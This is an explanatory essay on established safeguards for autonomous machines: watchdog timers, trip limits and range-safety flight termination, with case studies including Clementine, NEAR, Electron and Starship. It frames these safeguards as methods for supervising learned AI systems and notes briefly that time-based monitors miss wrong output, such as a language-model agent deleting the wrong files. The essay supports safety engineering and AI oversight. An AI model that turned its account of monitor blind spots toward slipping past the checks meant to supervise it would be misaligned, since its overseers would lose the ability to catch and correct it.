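# Watchdogs, range safety and independent monitors: established methods for safe autonomous operation and their use with learned AI systems

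## How autonomous machines are kept within safe limits

Autonomous machines, such as driverless trains, factory robots and spacecraft out of radio contact, can operate without a person controlling them from moment to moment. To keep such a machine safe, engineers generally add something simpler outside its control system that can stop the machine or take over from it. Examples include a switch on a gate, a timer, a radio receiver wired to an explosive charge, and a second computer running a backup controller.

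A robot arm behind a fence is a simple example. The fence has a gate with a switch on it, and when a worker opens the gate, the switch breaks a circuit and stops the arm, whether or not the arm's program is correct. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, in most circumstances the robot reaches a safe state automatically when someone enters the guarded space.

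A sensor measures a quantity (here, the position of the gate), a circuit compares it with a limit (the gate must be closed), the circuit acts if the limit is broken (it stops the motors), and the machine ends in a safe state. Other safeguards follow the same steps but measure different quantities. A reactor's shutdown system measures neutron levels, a rocket range tracks the vehicle's position, and a watchdog timer measures the time since a computer last sent a signal.

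The machine must also stay in the safe state until the danger has passed. In one accident described by OSHA, a robot had stopped, and a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the system was still in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, so the robot resumed its path and its arm struck him.

### Limits and the two kinds of error

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes, such as an arm moving with a person within its reach. A safe state is one in which the system does no harm, such as a parked vehicle or a shut-down reactor. The safe envelope is the set of states from which the available means of stopping or recovery can still prevent harm. For example, a car driving towards a wall that needs 25 metres to brake is already outside its envelope at 20 metres, even though it has not hit anything yet.

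The limit therefore has to lie some way inside the envelope. An ASTM International standard for unmanned aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets two boundaries for this reason. A backup takes control when the aircraft reaches the inner boundary, which leaves the backup room to work before the aircraft crosses the outer one, which counts as failure.

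A monitor observes the main system and determines whether it has crossed a limit or is about to. A trip is the protective action that a safeguard takes. It is called a false trip if the action wasn't needed, and a missed trip if the action was needed but didn't happen. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) gives the Buncefield oil depot in England as an example of a missed trip. A failed level sensor kept the high-level alarm silent while a tank filled, a separate safety switch then failed to shut off the incoming flow, and the overflow led to an explosion.

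A tighter limit usually leaves more time to act but causes more needless shutdowns. Engineers at a British refinery, in a case from PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), faced this trade-off with a high-temperature trip on a steam system and used two set points. When the temperature crosses the lower one, a timer starts, and the plant shuts down only if the temperature has not dropped back by the time the timer runs out. This gives the ordinary control system a chance to correct a mild failure. The higher set point covers a complete loss of cooling spray. PTQ calls its position a compromise, because mild failures would reach it if it were too low, and little time would remain to respond to a severe failure if it were too high.

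Requiring sensors to agree also reduces false trips. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design practice for planetary spacecraft, prescribes coinciding independent detections before any drastic response, such as giving up the downlink, that a faulty sensor could otherwise trigger. However, one dead sensor may then block a trip that the spacecraft needs.

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses it for safeguards that face a demand less than once a year, as Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* explains. The basic arithmetic is a multiplication:

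frequency of unprevented events = frequency of demands × probability of failure on demand

If a dangerous overpressure arises once in ten years and the relief system fails one time in a hundred when needed, an unrelieved overpressure should occur about once in a thousand years. This calculation holds only if whatever causes the overpressure does not also disable the relief system.

### The time available

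Time to harm is the time between the onset of a fault and the first moment at which harm can no longer be prevented. Every safeguard that works by reacting has to satisfy one inequality:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

A safety action is complete only when the machine has reached its safe state. A stop command that the controller sends promptly does not protect a worker who reaches the arm while it is still swinging.

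In machine guarding, designers place the sensing device far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a person can reach the danger. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), which reproduces the international standard ISO 13855 of 2010, gives the minimum distance between the two as S = (K × T) + C. K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the total stopping time, which is the safeguard's reaction time plus the time the machine then takes to stop. C is how far a hand can get past the device before the device reacts.

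A light curtain is a row of beams that detects objects interrupting it. For a curtain that can detect an object 30 millimetres across, the standard sets the approach speed, K, at 2,000 millimetres per second and the added distance, C, at 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. If the machine takes 0.15 seconds to stop, the curtain must stand at least 300 + 128 = 428 millimetres from the danger. If worn brakes add 0.03 seconds, the required distance becomes 488 millimetres, and a curtain fixed at 428 is too close even though its electronics work perfectly. American practice for presses allows for this. The formula in ISHN's *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode* has separate terms for the response times of the sensing device and control system and for the machine's stopping time, plus extra time for variation in the brakes.

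The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 covers walking and reaching but not running, jumping or falling, so the calculated distance protects people only if they walk or reach toward the hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) has since replaced that edition and added cases such as mobile machinery. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives a formula also based on speed multiplied by time. Some guards prevent a person from reaching the machine before it stops. EHS Today's *Calculating Safe Mounting Distances for Safeguards* describes interlock switches that keep the door locked until the dangerous motion has ended.

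"Process safety time" is the term in chemical plants for much the same quantity. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger point by the process's rate of change. One of their cases is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (a rate chosen here for illustration), it would go from the alarm setting to the design limit in ten minutes.

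Ten minutes is too short for an operator to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The industry guidance that Akintoye and Harrow cite recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes when plant safety depends on the operator's response. They simulated three failures in a unit that separates xylene, and in all three the available time fell well below that minimum. They concluded that an alarm to the operator could not count as an effective layer of protection. In such cases the protective action has to be automatic.

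How much margin to leave is partly a matter of judgment. A common rule of thumb keeps the response time of a plant's safety system below half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls that rule somewhat arbitrary. He measures time from the trip point, because it may be impossible to know when the original fault occurred, and treats the margin as an allowance for ageing. Valves stick and sensors foul, so a system that responds in time when new may respond too late after years of service. Over ten years, the 50% rule lets response time grow by about 7% a year, compounded. That is too generous for an electrical switch in clean conditions and perhaps about right for a valve in a dirty pipe. Dearden proposes estimating the growth separately for the sensor, the logic and the valve, and requiring that their combined response time still fit within the process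 safety time at the end of the service period.

### When stopping is safe and when it is not

A train is usually safe when stopped. The Docklands Light Railway in London runs without drivers, and McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues report in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that systems of this kind have good safety records. They also note that these systems run in a controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the track and signals control the traffic. A stopped train still depends on these controls, because it is safe only while the next train stays clear of it.

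A robot can still injure someone after all its power is cut. OSHA notes that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let an arm drop on a worker.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its safeguard must keep it flying. The ASTM standard therefore allows backups to be "fail functional" as well as "fail safe". One of its examples is a generic ground-collision avoidance system, a type the US Air Force has fielded on F-16s. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent, then hands control to an autopilot that performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. The supervised component here is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

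The right response to a fault on a spacecraft depends on the stage of the mission. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's usual response is "safing", in which the spacecraft switches off non-essential equipment, keeps itself able to receive commands, and stays in that state, typically for two weeks, while engineers on the ground work out what happened. During a critical event such as entering orbit around a planet, fault protection must instead put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, because a probe that shuts down its engine halfway through the burn may miss the planet for good.

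### Showing that a part is correct, or limiting what it can do

Before a component is used, engineers can establish that it behaves correctly by controlling how they design it, analysing it and testing it. The ASTM standard calls this design-time assurance, and it is the traditional method for aircraft electronics. The alternative is run-time assurance, which keeps an unverified component safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when necessary. Under the standard, engineers can use run-time assurance for any function that has not gone through the accepted design process, whether because it came off the shelf with no records or because, like machine-learning software, it is hard to analyse by the usual methods.

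Run-time assurance reduces how much of a system must be proven safe in advance, but the monitor, the switch and the backup still need design-time assurance, at a level that depends on how bad a failure would be. The method protects the system only when the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can handle it. Even an excellent monitor adds no protection without a workable backup. The standard also warns designers against using the method to excuse a badly designed main component.

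### A short chronology

The dead-man's handle, which came into use on electric railways around 1900, cuts the power and applies the brakes when the driver lets go. A later version for robots is the three-position switch that OSHA describes for workers who program a robot from inside its safety fence. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the worker releases or clenches the switch.

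The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had an automatic safety rod when it first ran on 2 December 1942. The rod had tripped falsely that morning because the operators had set its limit too low. American missile ranges developed flight termination, the deliberate ending of a stray rocket's flight, from the late 1940s. In July 1962 a range safety officer destroyed the Venus probe Mariner 1 within minutes of launch. Watchdog timers, which reset or stop a computer that fails to signal in time, spread with onboard and industrial computers over the following decades. The lunar probe Clementine, which lost its thruster fuel to a software fault in 1994, became a common example of why engineers should fit and use them. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple,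 verified one.

ASTM first approved its run-time assurance standard in 2017, and the 2021 edition includes an appendix on a machine-learning autopilot. This application is less settled than the older ones. McDermid and colleagues argue that the established safety principles still hold for autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement their methods when a machine has learned to perceive or decide from data, because nobody has written its objectives down directly. Whether they are right depends on how each method works, why engineers came to accept it, and whether those reasons still apply when the supervised component is learned.

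## Watchdog timers: detecting a system that has gone silent

A computer that has crashed usually cannot report the crash. Engineers therefore make it report regularly that it is still running, and a watchdog timer registers a fault if a report is missing. NASA's training slides on spacecraft software (2022) divide software failures into "fail silent" failures, in which the computers stop producing output, and "erroneous output" failures, in which the software does the wrong thing. A stopped program is much easier to detect, and most systems have a watchdog timer for that purpose.

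### How the timer works

When the computer starts, its software loads a number into the timer, which counts down at a steady rate. The main program runs in a loop, reading the sensors, working out what to do, and sending commands to the motors or valves. Once in each pass it sends the timer a short signal that resets the count to its starting value, so the count never reaches zero while the loop keeps running.

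If the program gets stuck, the signals stop and the count runs out. The timer then resets the processor, which starts again from its first instruction. In some machines the timer instead opens a relay that cuts power to the motors, and the machine stays in its safe state until someone restarts it. As with the dead-man's handle on a train, the absence of a signal triggers the protective action, so a broken signal wire causes a false trip instead of preventing a necessary one.

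Restarting helps because many crashes come from a rare coincidence of timing or a corrupted value in memory, and a fresh start clears both. But restarting does not repair the program, so the crash returns if the same conditions return. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures in American national security space missions, recommends that every spacecraft be able to reboot without getting stuck in endless reset cycles. A common precaution is for the software to record why it restarted and enter a restricted mode after several resets in a row.

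### Choosing the timeout

The timeout is the longest gap between signals that the timer allows. For a watchdog, the general inequality for safeguards that react becomes:

timeout + reset time < time to harm

Suppose harm becomes unavoidable 500 milliseconds after a controller hangs, and a reset takes 250 milliseconds, including the time to return the outputs to safe values. In the worst case, the program hangs just after sending a signal, so the whole timeout passes before the timer acts. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the machine is safe after 100 + 250 = 350 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds before the limit. With a timeout of 300 milliseconds, it is safe only after 550 milliseconds, which is 50 milliseconds too late, even though the timer worked as designed. NASA sets the same kind of time limit for its safety-critical software.

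A very short timeout can also reset a healthy machine. If the program's loop normally takes 20 milliseconds but takes 80 when the computer is busy, a 60-millisecond timeout would cause a reset during busy periods. The designer therefore needs to know the longest normal pass through the loop, which is harder to establish than the average one. The designer also needs to allow for error in the timer's clock. If the clock can run 20% fast or slow, a nominal 100-millisecond timeout may expire after anything from 80 to 120 milliseconds, and 80 leaves no margin for the busy program.

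The rule of thumb from chemical plants, which keeps the response within half the available time, would allow only 250 milliseconds here, and the reset alone takes that long. To get this margin, a designer could wire the timer to cut power to the outputs directly and let the computer restart afterwards, provided the machine is safe without power.

### Faults that a simple timer misses

If the timer and the processor share a clock, a failure of that clock stops both, and no reset follows. A shared clock that runs slow also goes undetected, because it slows the program and the countdown equally. A timer with its own clock can detect both faults. Designers may also lock the timer's settings after start-up so that a runaway program cannot switch it off. These faults are small examples of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

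A simple timer also accepts signals that come too early. If a memory error makes a 70-millisecond loop skip its sensor readings and finish in 5 milliseconds, the signals keep arriving and the timer never runs out. A windowed watchdog trips on early signals as well as late ones. With a window of 50 to 100 milliseconds after the last signal, it would detect the shortened loop on the first pass.

A badly damaged program can also keep sending a signal at the right intervals, for instance if only a fragment containing the signal instruction still runs. Question-and-answer watchdogs are more likely to detect this. A separate chip sends the processor a number, the processor performs a fixed calculation on it, and the chip checks that the right answer comes back within the time allowed. Because the number changes, repeating an old reply fails. In some designs, each part of the safety program contributes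 a piece of the answer, so the reply is correct only if every part has run in the right order.

Larger programs consist of several tasks that take turns on the processor, and one task can hang while the others continue. If a task that is still running signals the watchdog timer, the timer does not detect the one that has stopped. To prevent this, each task sets its own marker when it completes a cycle. A supervising routine signals the timer only when every marker is set, then clears the markers for the next cycle. A task that runs once a second can have a longer deadline than one that runs a hundred times a second.

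NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander had a software check of this kind. After it landed in July 1997, its computer began to reset itself. A low-priority task that collected weather data sometimes locked a resource needed by the urgent task that distributed data from the spacecraft's main data bus. While the weather task held the lock, medium-priority work could interrupt it, which left the urgent task waiting for less important work. Another task checked each cycle whether the data distribution had finished, and reset the computer if it had not. Each reset returned the lander to working order, but it cut short that day's remaining activities and did not remove the cause. Engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate system on Earth, then changed a setting on the lander so that a task holding the lock would temporarily take on the priority of any more urgent task waiting for it.

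### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft can lose radio contact while its computer is working normally. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a timer for detecting this. The timer counts down continuously, usually from several days, and resets each time the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft's software responds as if a fault is preventing commands from getting through. The fault may be a broken receiver, an antenna pointing the wrong way, or an earlier command that switched the radio off by mistake. It may also be on the ground, in which case the spacecraft reconfigures itself needlessly.

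Restarting the computer might not restore contact, so the spacecraft tries one configuration after another. On Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn, the first step was the usual safing, with the main antenna pointed at the Sun and the radio in a known state. The spacecraft then waited 15 hours for engineers to try to reach it. If they failed, it began swapping radio units for their spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes, and finally switched to its backup computer.

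The sequence repeated until a command arrived, unlike other fault responses on these spacecraft. Morgan explains that those eventually disable themselves, because otherwise a false alarm could keep one running forever. A spacecraft that cannot hear from Earth has less to lose if it keeps trying, since stopping in the wrong configuration could mean losing it for good.

### Clementine: a timer inside the computer that failed

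Clementine was a small spacecraft that the US Department of Defense launched in January 1994 to test lightweight sensors. It mapped the Moon and was then due to fly past the asteroid Geographos. On 7 May its control processor held thrusters open for 11 minutes, according to *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), a review board's report on a later accident. *Crash and Burn*, an article on software failures in spacecraft, reports that four of the 12 thrusters were open. They used up the propellant and left the spacecraft spinning, and it never flew past the asteroid.

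Accounts differ on why nothing closed the valves. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the computer froze immediately after commanding a thruster to fire. The watchdog meant to prevent excessive firing was software on the same computer, so it could not run. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) appears to describe the same accident, though its abstract does not name the spacecraft. It attributes the accident to a defective countdown timer. Engineers had written a patch for the timer, but a new software upload left it out. They had also planned an independent watchdog timer but never built it because the project was short of resources.

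These accounts are mostly compatible. Clementine could have had a faulty software timer, a computer that froze, and no separate timer to act in its place. Hoffman and colleagues describe software timers, each meant to limit a thruster firing to 100 milliseconds. But they call the bug in these timers undetected, whereas NASA describes engineers writing a patch for it. The Aerospace Corporation lists patches that the team prepared but did not upload, which supports NASA's account. In favor of the board's account, its source was an internal memorandum dated 26 May 1994, less than three weeks after the accident.

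What would have saved the mission depends on which account is correct. If the timer's code was the only problem, the missing patch might have been enough. If the computer had frozen, even a perfect timer program would have stopped with it. A separate hardware timer that closed the valves would have worked in either case.

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) gives the cause only as a software error, but its account of the project helps in judging the other explanations. The team had 22 months from approval to launch, and had not finished writing and testing the software by then. A rigid budget left too little money in the last months before launch. There were numerous computer crashes during the flight, and the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. These conditions make a frozen computer, a forgotten patch and a timer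 dropped for lack of resources all plausible, but do not establish which was decisive.

### NEAR: a false trip and a faulty response

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory operated the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft and had designed it with Clementine's loss in mind. A digital circuit called a one-shot opened a thruster valve for only 20 or 40 milliseconds and then closed it. A longer firing required the software to keep sending new commands, so a frozen computer could not hold a valve open.

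On 20 December 1998, the NEAR spacecraft began the first and largest of the engine burns meant to put it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes but stopped within a fraction of a second. Fault-protection software checked the spacecraft's sideways acceleration against a limit of 0.10 metres per second squared, to detect an engine pushing in the wrong direction. The normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15, so the software aborted the burn.

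This was a false trip. The same engine had produced a similar jolt in July 1997, the only other time NEAR had used it, but the team had not recognised what this meant for the limit. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the brief start-up, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or used a higher limit then.

An abort should still have left NEAR safe. The spacecraft normally turned itself with reaction wheels, motor-driven wheels that rotate it one way as they speed up the other way. For the burn, engineers had switched this job to thrusters. The abort script, a stored list of commands, lacked the command to switch it back to the wheels. That command was in the 1997 version of the script, and the board could not establish when or why someone removed it. NEAR's thrusters started turning it towards the Sun, and then the script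 cut their power. The wheels took over but could not stop the turn in time, and the spacecraft turned past its target orientation.

Thirty-seven seconds after the abort, engineers lost radio contact. They did not regain it for 27 hours.

During that time NEAR repeatedly fired its thrusters to shed excess rotation, an operation called a momentum dump. When the first dump ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few seconds. Because of the missing command, the control software used them in that time to turn the spacecraft back towards the Sun. This added so much momentum that a second dump began at once.

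The control software was supposed to end each dump after 270 seconds, and a separate fault-protection rule would take effect at 300. Delays at the start of each dump used up the 30-second margin. The second dump triggered the rule as excessive thruster use, which switched control to the backup computer. That computer finally restored the wheels as the normal means of turning, but the dumping continued and the rule switched computers again.

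After five switches the rule reached its built-in limit and stopped intervening. Such a limit keeps a false alarm from triggering a response forever, but here the problem was still present. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. Most of the fuel loss probably occurred in this period. In all, NEAR used 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by 96 metres per second. The onboard software eventually stabilised the spacecraft facing the Sun, and the team carried out a replacement burn on 3 January 1999. NEAR's arrival in orbit slipped by 13 months, to February 2000.

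Hoffman and colleagues never fully explained why the recovery took so long. They ran 128 simulations and found 17 errors in the software and its stored settings. The simulated spacecraft always recovered much sooner than the real one had, unless they introduced another fault. They could account for roughly the first 47 minutes. The real spacecraft's data recorder had lost its contents when low voltage shut it down about an hour after the abort.

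### Did a hardware watchdog save NEAR?

The Aerospace Corporation contrasts Clementine's failure with NEAR's later success. In its account, NEAR had a similar computer crash and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but a hard-wired watchdog instantly cut off each firing and the spacecraft survived.

The review board's findings do not support this. The thrusters fired thousands of times, and the one-shot circuits limited each pulse to 40 milliseconds. But Hoffman and colleagues were certain that no processor had reset during the event, and they found no evidence of a hardware failure in any of the six. The fault-protection software had deliberately switched between control computers. The thrusters kept firing because working computers kept commanding new pulses, which the one-shots were not designed to block.

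The hardware may still have prevented a worse outcome. No processor controlled the thrusters during the seven to nine seconds a control computer took to start. In one simulation, a replica of the spacecraft's electronics kept responding to an old command and held a simulated thruster open for more than 30 seconds. The board explains that this could not happen on NEAR because its thruster circuits switch off when no valid control computer is running. That is a good reason to build such a circuit, but the board does not credit the one-shots with saving the spacecraft.

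### Wrong output delivered on time

A watchdog timer would not have triggered during most of NEAR's fuel loss, because the computers were running and their commands arrived on time. NASA (2024) lists the typical causes of software going silent as a halted operating system, a forbidden memory access, an endless loop, or a task that never gets processor time. The typical causes it lists for wrong output are a missing requirement, a wrong unit or sign, an unexpected sensor reading, or a mistaken command. The problems with NEAR's acceleration limit and abort script were both causes of wrong output.

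Refinements to the timer narrow this gap only slightly. A processor can correctly answer every question from a question-and-answer watchdog while sending steering commands with the wrong sign, because the questions test whether it can calculate, not whether the commands are right. A time limit on a language-model agent has the same weakness, since the agent can delete the wrong files well before the limit expires.

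Detecting a wrong output requires something to check it against, such as a permitted range of positions or a second calculation. NASA gives independent monitoring as an example of a remedy, and people have done most of this monitoring on space systems.

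## Range safety: ending a flight before it can harm the public

A launch range is a launch site and the sea or land that its rockets fly over. At American ranges, a range safety officer who has no part in steering the rocket has traditionally watched each flight, with the power to end it by radio command. Unlike a watchdog timer, the officer checks the machine's output from outside, by comparing where the wreckage would land with a line on a map.

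Bull and Lanzi, in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describe the equipment used to track a rocket and end its flight. Radars track the rocket, and computers at a control centre work out its course. If the officer decides to end the flight, a high-powered transmitter signals receivers on board. Those receivers, their batteries and the explosive charges they set off make up the flight termination system, which is separate from the rocket's guidance.

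### From position to impact point

A rocket high above the open sea may already be moving fast enough to land on a town. Officers therefore watch the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Two formulas give a rough value, ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth:

time to fall = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

distance travelled = u × time to fall

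Here h is the rocket's height, v its upward speed, u its horizontal speed, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A rocket 20 kilometres up, climbing at 500 metres per second and moving out to sea at 400, would take about 133 seconds to fall and land 53 kilometres further out.

These formulas treat the wreckage as one object falling through a vacuum. Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a set of NASA slides, warns that the simple impact point they give is not enough for safety decisions. A dense engine part lands close to that point, but a light panel slows in the air, falls short and drifts with the wind. Analysts therefore predict an area of debris around the point.

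Near the end of the climb to orbit, a small gain in speed moves the impact point much farther downrange, so it can cross a country in seconds. Once the rocket is in orbit, it no longer has an impact point.

### Placing the destruct line

The destruct line marks how far the impact point may go before the officer must end the flight. Suppose the engines of the rocket in the example accelerate it towards an inhabited island at 20 metres per second squared. The impact point then moves about 2.6 kilometres every second.

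Ending the flight takes time. According to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a ground team has three to five seconds to abort, including about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. If the engines run for three seconds after the impact point crosses the line, the point moves another 8 kilometres. Suppose also that the blast and the wind can carry debris 6 kilometres beyond that point, and that tracking may be wrong by 1 kilometre. The line must then lie at least 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 kilometres short of the island. If it ran along the shore, debris could land 15 kilometres inland even if the equipment worked correctly and the officer made no mistakes.

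The US launch rules, in eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, call such lines flight safety limits. Operators must allow for the delay before the termination system acts, the physics of the falling debris, and the possible loss of tracking data. They must also avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than continuing the flight. For example, destroying a rocket while its impact point is crossing the island could drop debris there that would otherwise have passed overhead.

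Ranges place a "gate" ahead of the land, which a rocket may cross only if it is in good enough condition to get past the land. If a critical measurement is outside its expected range, US rules require an abort before the rocket enters a period of much greater public exposure.

Explosive charges usually end the flight by cutting open the propellant tanks. This stops the thrust and disperses the propellant in the air, so that a full tank does not explode on the ground. Some vehicles only shut off their engines, which scatters less debris but may bring the vehicle down in one piece with propellant still aboard. For drones, Mobility Engineering describes cutting the fuel supply to the motor so that the drone crashes away from people.

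### Why the system is separate from the rocket

A rocket with a faulty gyroscope can fly smoothly in the wrong direction while its guidance computer detects no error. If the range relied on that computer for the rocket's position, it could miss the deviation too. If the guidance system shared a power supply with the charges for destroying the rocket, one power failure could disable both. Bull and Lanzi therefore list complete functional independence from the rocket among the main features of NASA's design for an onboard safety system. The system has its own batteries and navigation sensors.

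The separate system also has an easier task than the guidance computer because it only needs to establish where the debris would land. It does not have to find a good path to orbit or work out why an engine is losing pressure. A rocket that has lost an engine and cannot reach orbit may keep flying for a while if the sea beneath it is empty.

In practice, the decision to end a flight depends partly on how well the rocket is flying. An American operator must end a flight that can no longer achieve a useful mission if continuing would increase the risk to the public. Bull and Lanzi note that most ranges also let the officer end a flight for "obvious erratic flight", which leaves room for personal judgment.

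Officers also need to know how long a rocket may fly without tracking data, which range engineers call its green time. If the impact point is 26 kilometres from the line and can move at most 2.6 kilometres a second, it needs at least ten seconds to reach the line. After ten seconds without data, the officer can no longer rule out that the impact point has crossed the line, and must end the flight even if nothing is wrong with the rocket.

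### Electron: a sound rocket lost to a ground fault

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes later, when the rocket was about 224 kilometres up, the ground equipment stopped supplying reliable position data, and safety officials ended the flight. Rocket Lab's investigation, published that August, found that the rocket had been on course.

The fault was in a ground device that a contractor used to turn the rocket's radio signals into position data for the safety officials. The contractor had not switched on a setting that corrects transmission errors, which left much of the data corrupted. Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment did not have this problem during the flight. When the company's engineers later played the recorded signals through a correctly configured device, they got good position data.

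This was a false trip, but the officials had followed their rules. They could not tell whether the rocket was off course or healthy with a broken data link, and if it was off course, waiting might have left it too late to protect people. The company lost its rocket, but nobody on the ground was harmed. Range safety openly accepts losing some healthy rockets to protect the public, and this works because the loss falls on the launch company, not the public.

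The loss also exposed a weakness in how the range had achieved independence. A good copy of the data existed, but the people making the decision were looking at a different one. A second independent source would have shown them that the fault might be on the ground.

### Moving the decision on board

Ground-based range safety was expensive. Bull and Lanzi put the average range cost of each Atlas or Delta launch attempt at about $500,000, with another $200,000 to test the termination and tracking equipment. Radio signals travel in straight lines, so a long flight needed more radars and transmitters along the route, often at remote sites. Some dangers near the launch pad also developed too fast for a person to react.

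An autonomous flight safety system moves the sensors, the impact prediction and the decision to end the flight onto the rocket. The unit finds its position by combining satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Radio noise, jamming or the rocket's own exhaust can disrupt satellite signals. None of these affects inertial sensors, but their errors build up over time, so the unit uses satellite readings to correct them. The software compares the sensors and rejects any whose position falls outside the main group.

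Range safety officials and the operator agree on the rules before launch and load them into the unit as a file that people can read. The design that Bull and Lanzi describe has four types:

| Type of rule | What the unit checks |
|---|---|
| Threshold | whether a measured value, such as speed or the time of an engine start, is outside its limit |
| Boundary | whether the rocket or its impact point is inside or outside a marked area |
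| Gate | whether the rocket or its impact point has passed a fixed or moving line |
| Green time | whether the rocket could break a limit while the unit has no valid position data |

To keep a single bad reading from destroying a rocket, the unit runs a timer that counts up while a rule is broken and down while it is not, and fires only when the count passes a set value. Suppose the value is 0.9 seconds and a rocket alternates between 0.4 seconds outside a limit and 0.1 seconds inside. The count rises to 0.4, drops to 0.3, rises to 0.7, drops to 0.6, and passes 0.9 during the third spell outside. If the timer reset to zero whenever the rocket came back inside, a rocket flying along the limit would never trip it.

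Several processors apply the rules separately, and a hardware circuit counts their votes. In NASA's design, the flight ends if at least half of the processors vote to end it. With two processors, either one can therefore fire the charges alone. With three, one faulty processor cannot destroy a healthy rocket or stop the other two from destroying a stray one. Before launch, the same circuit requires a unanimous vote that the rocket is ready. Simpson adds that the software must produce a regular pulse, which a separate circuit monitors, so the safety system has its own watchdog timer.

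NASA's team first tried the unit in a van and a light aircraft in 2005. In April 2006 the unit flew on a sounding rocket, with ordinary rules on one processor and three extra rules on the other that a normal flight would break. One of the extra rules was to destroy the two-stage rocket if a third stage did not ignite. The second processor issued all three destruct commands, and the first issued none. The unit was not connected to explosives in this or any other test in the programme.

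A harder test came in March 2007 on SpaceX's Falcon 1, which failed to reach orbit. Both processors issued a destruct command when the rocket broke a moving-gate rule meant to catch erratic flight. But according to Simpson, faulty satellite data had earlier caused one processor to register the end of the first-stage burn too soon. Such an error matters because some rules apply only during a particular phase of flight.

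### Checking the rules and the software

People still decide when an autonomous system should end a flight, but they have to do so before launch, for every situation they can foresee. An officer could recognise erratic flight without having defined it. According to Simpson's slides, an autonomous unit has to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind", and no requirements for doing so existed at the time.

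NASA's team tested its rules against a core set of 20 simulations on two vehicles. The simulations included a rocket that never turns from the vertical, one that tumbles, and one that loses all its data at liftoff. Simulations like these show whether the unit applies its rules correctly in the chosen cases, but they cannot show that the rules cover every dangerous case.

Software requirements lagged behind the hardware. NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* reports that in late 2015 the common standard for termination systems at US ranges had no software requirements of its own for autonomous units. The federal launch rules now require a test team independent of the developers for safety-critical software and bar anyone from approving their own work. NASA found errors in its own version of the software during testing. The delay in certifying it was a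 main reason Rocket Lab's first launch from Virginia slipped from 2020 to January 2023.

In February 2017 a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Florida under an autonomous system. According to a Mobility Engineering article on one of the manufacturers, every vehicle launching from a federal range would need an autonomous unit from 2025. The Air Force Safety Center's *Vandenberg Safety Team Earns Highest Rating, Sets Standard for Space Launch Safety* describes a slightly narrower Space Force requirement that covers most launch vehicles.

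### Starship: a command without immediate effect

SpaceX's Starship made its first full test flight from Texas on 20 April 2023. Leaking propellant caused fires at the base of the booster. The fires cut the connection to the main flight computer, and the vehicle went out of control and began to tumble. Its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. SpaceX reported that September that all the detonators had fired as expected, but that the vehicle broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition, following an unexpected delay. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had said the delay was about 40 seconds.

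Because the safety system was separate from the rest of the rocket, it could still act after the booster had lost its main computer. The decision to end the flight was also correct. The last step failed because the charges did not do enough damage to break up the vehicle at once.

In the earlier example, an extra 40 seconds of thrust would move the impact point about 90 kilometres, far beyond a 15-kilometre margin. Starship was tumbling, so its impact point moved much less, and nobody was hurt. The position of every destruct line depends on an assumed delay between the command and the end of thrust, and on this flight the assumption was wrong. SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, required more analysis and testing of it before the next flight.

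On that flight, in November 2023, the upper stage shut down its engines early after a fire. The safety system detected a flight rule violation and destroyed the stage at an altitude of about 150 kilometres.

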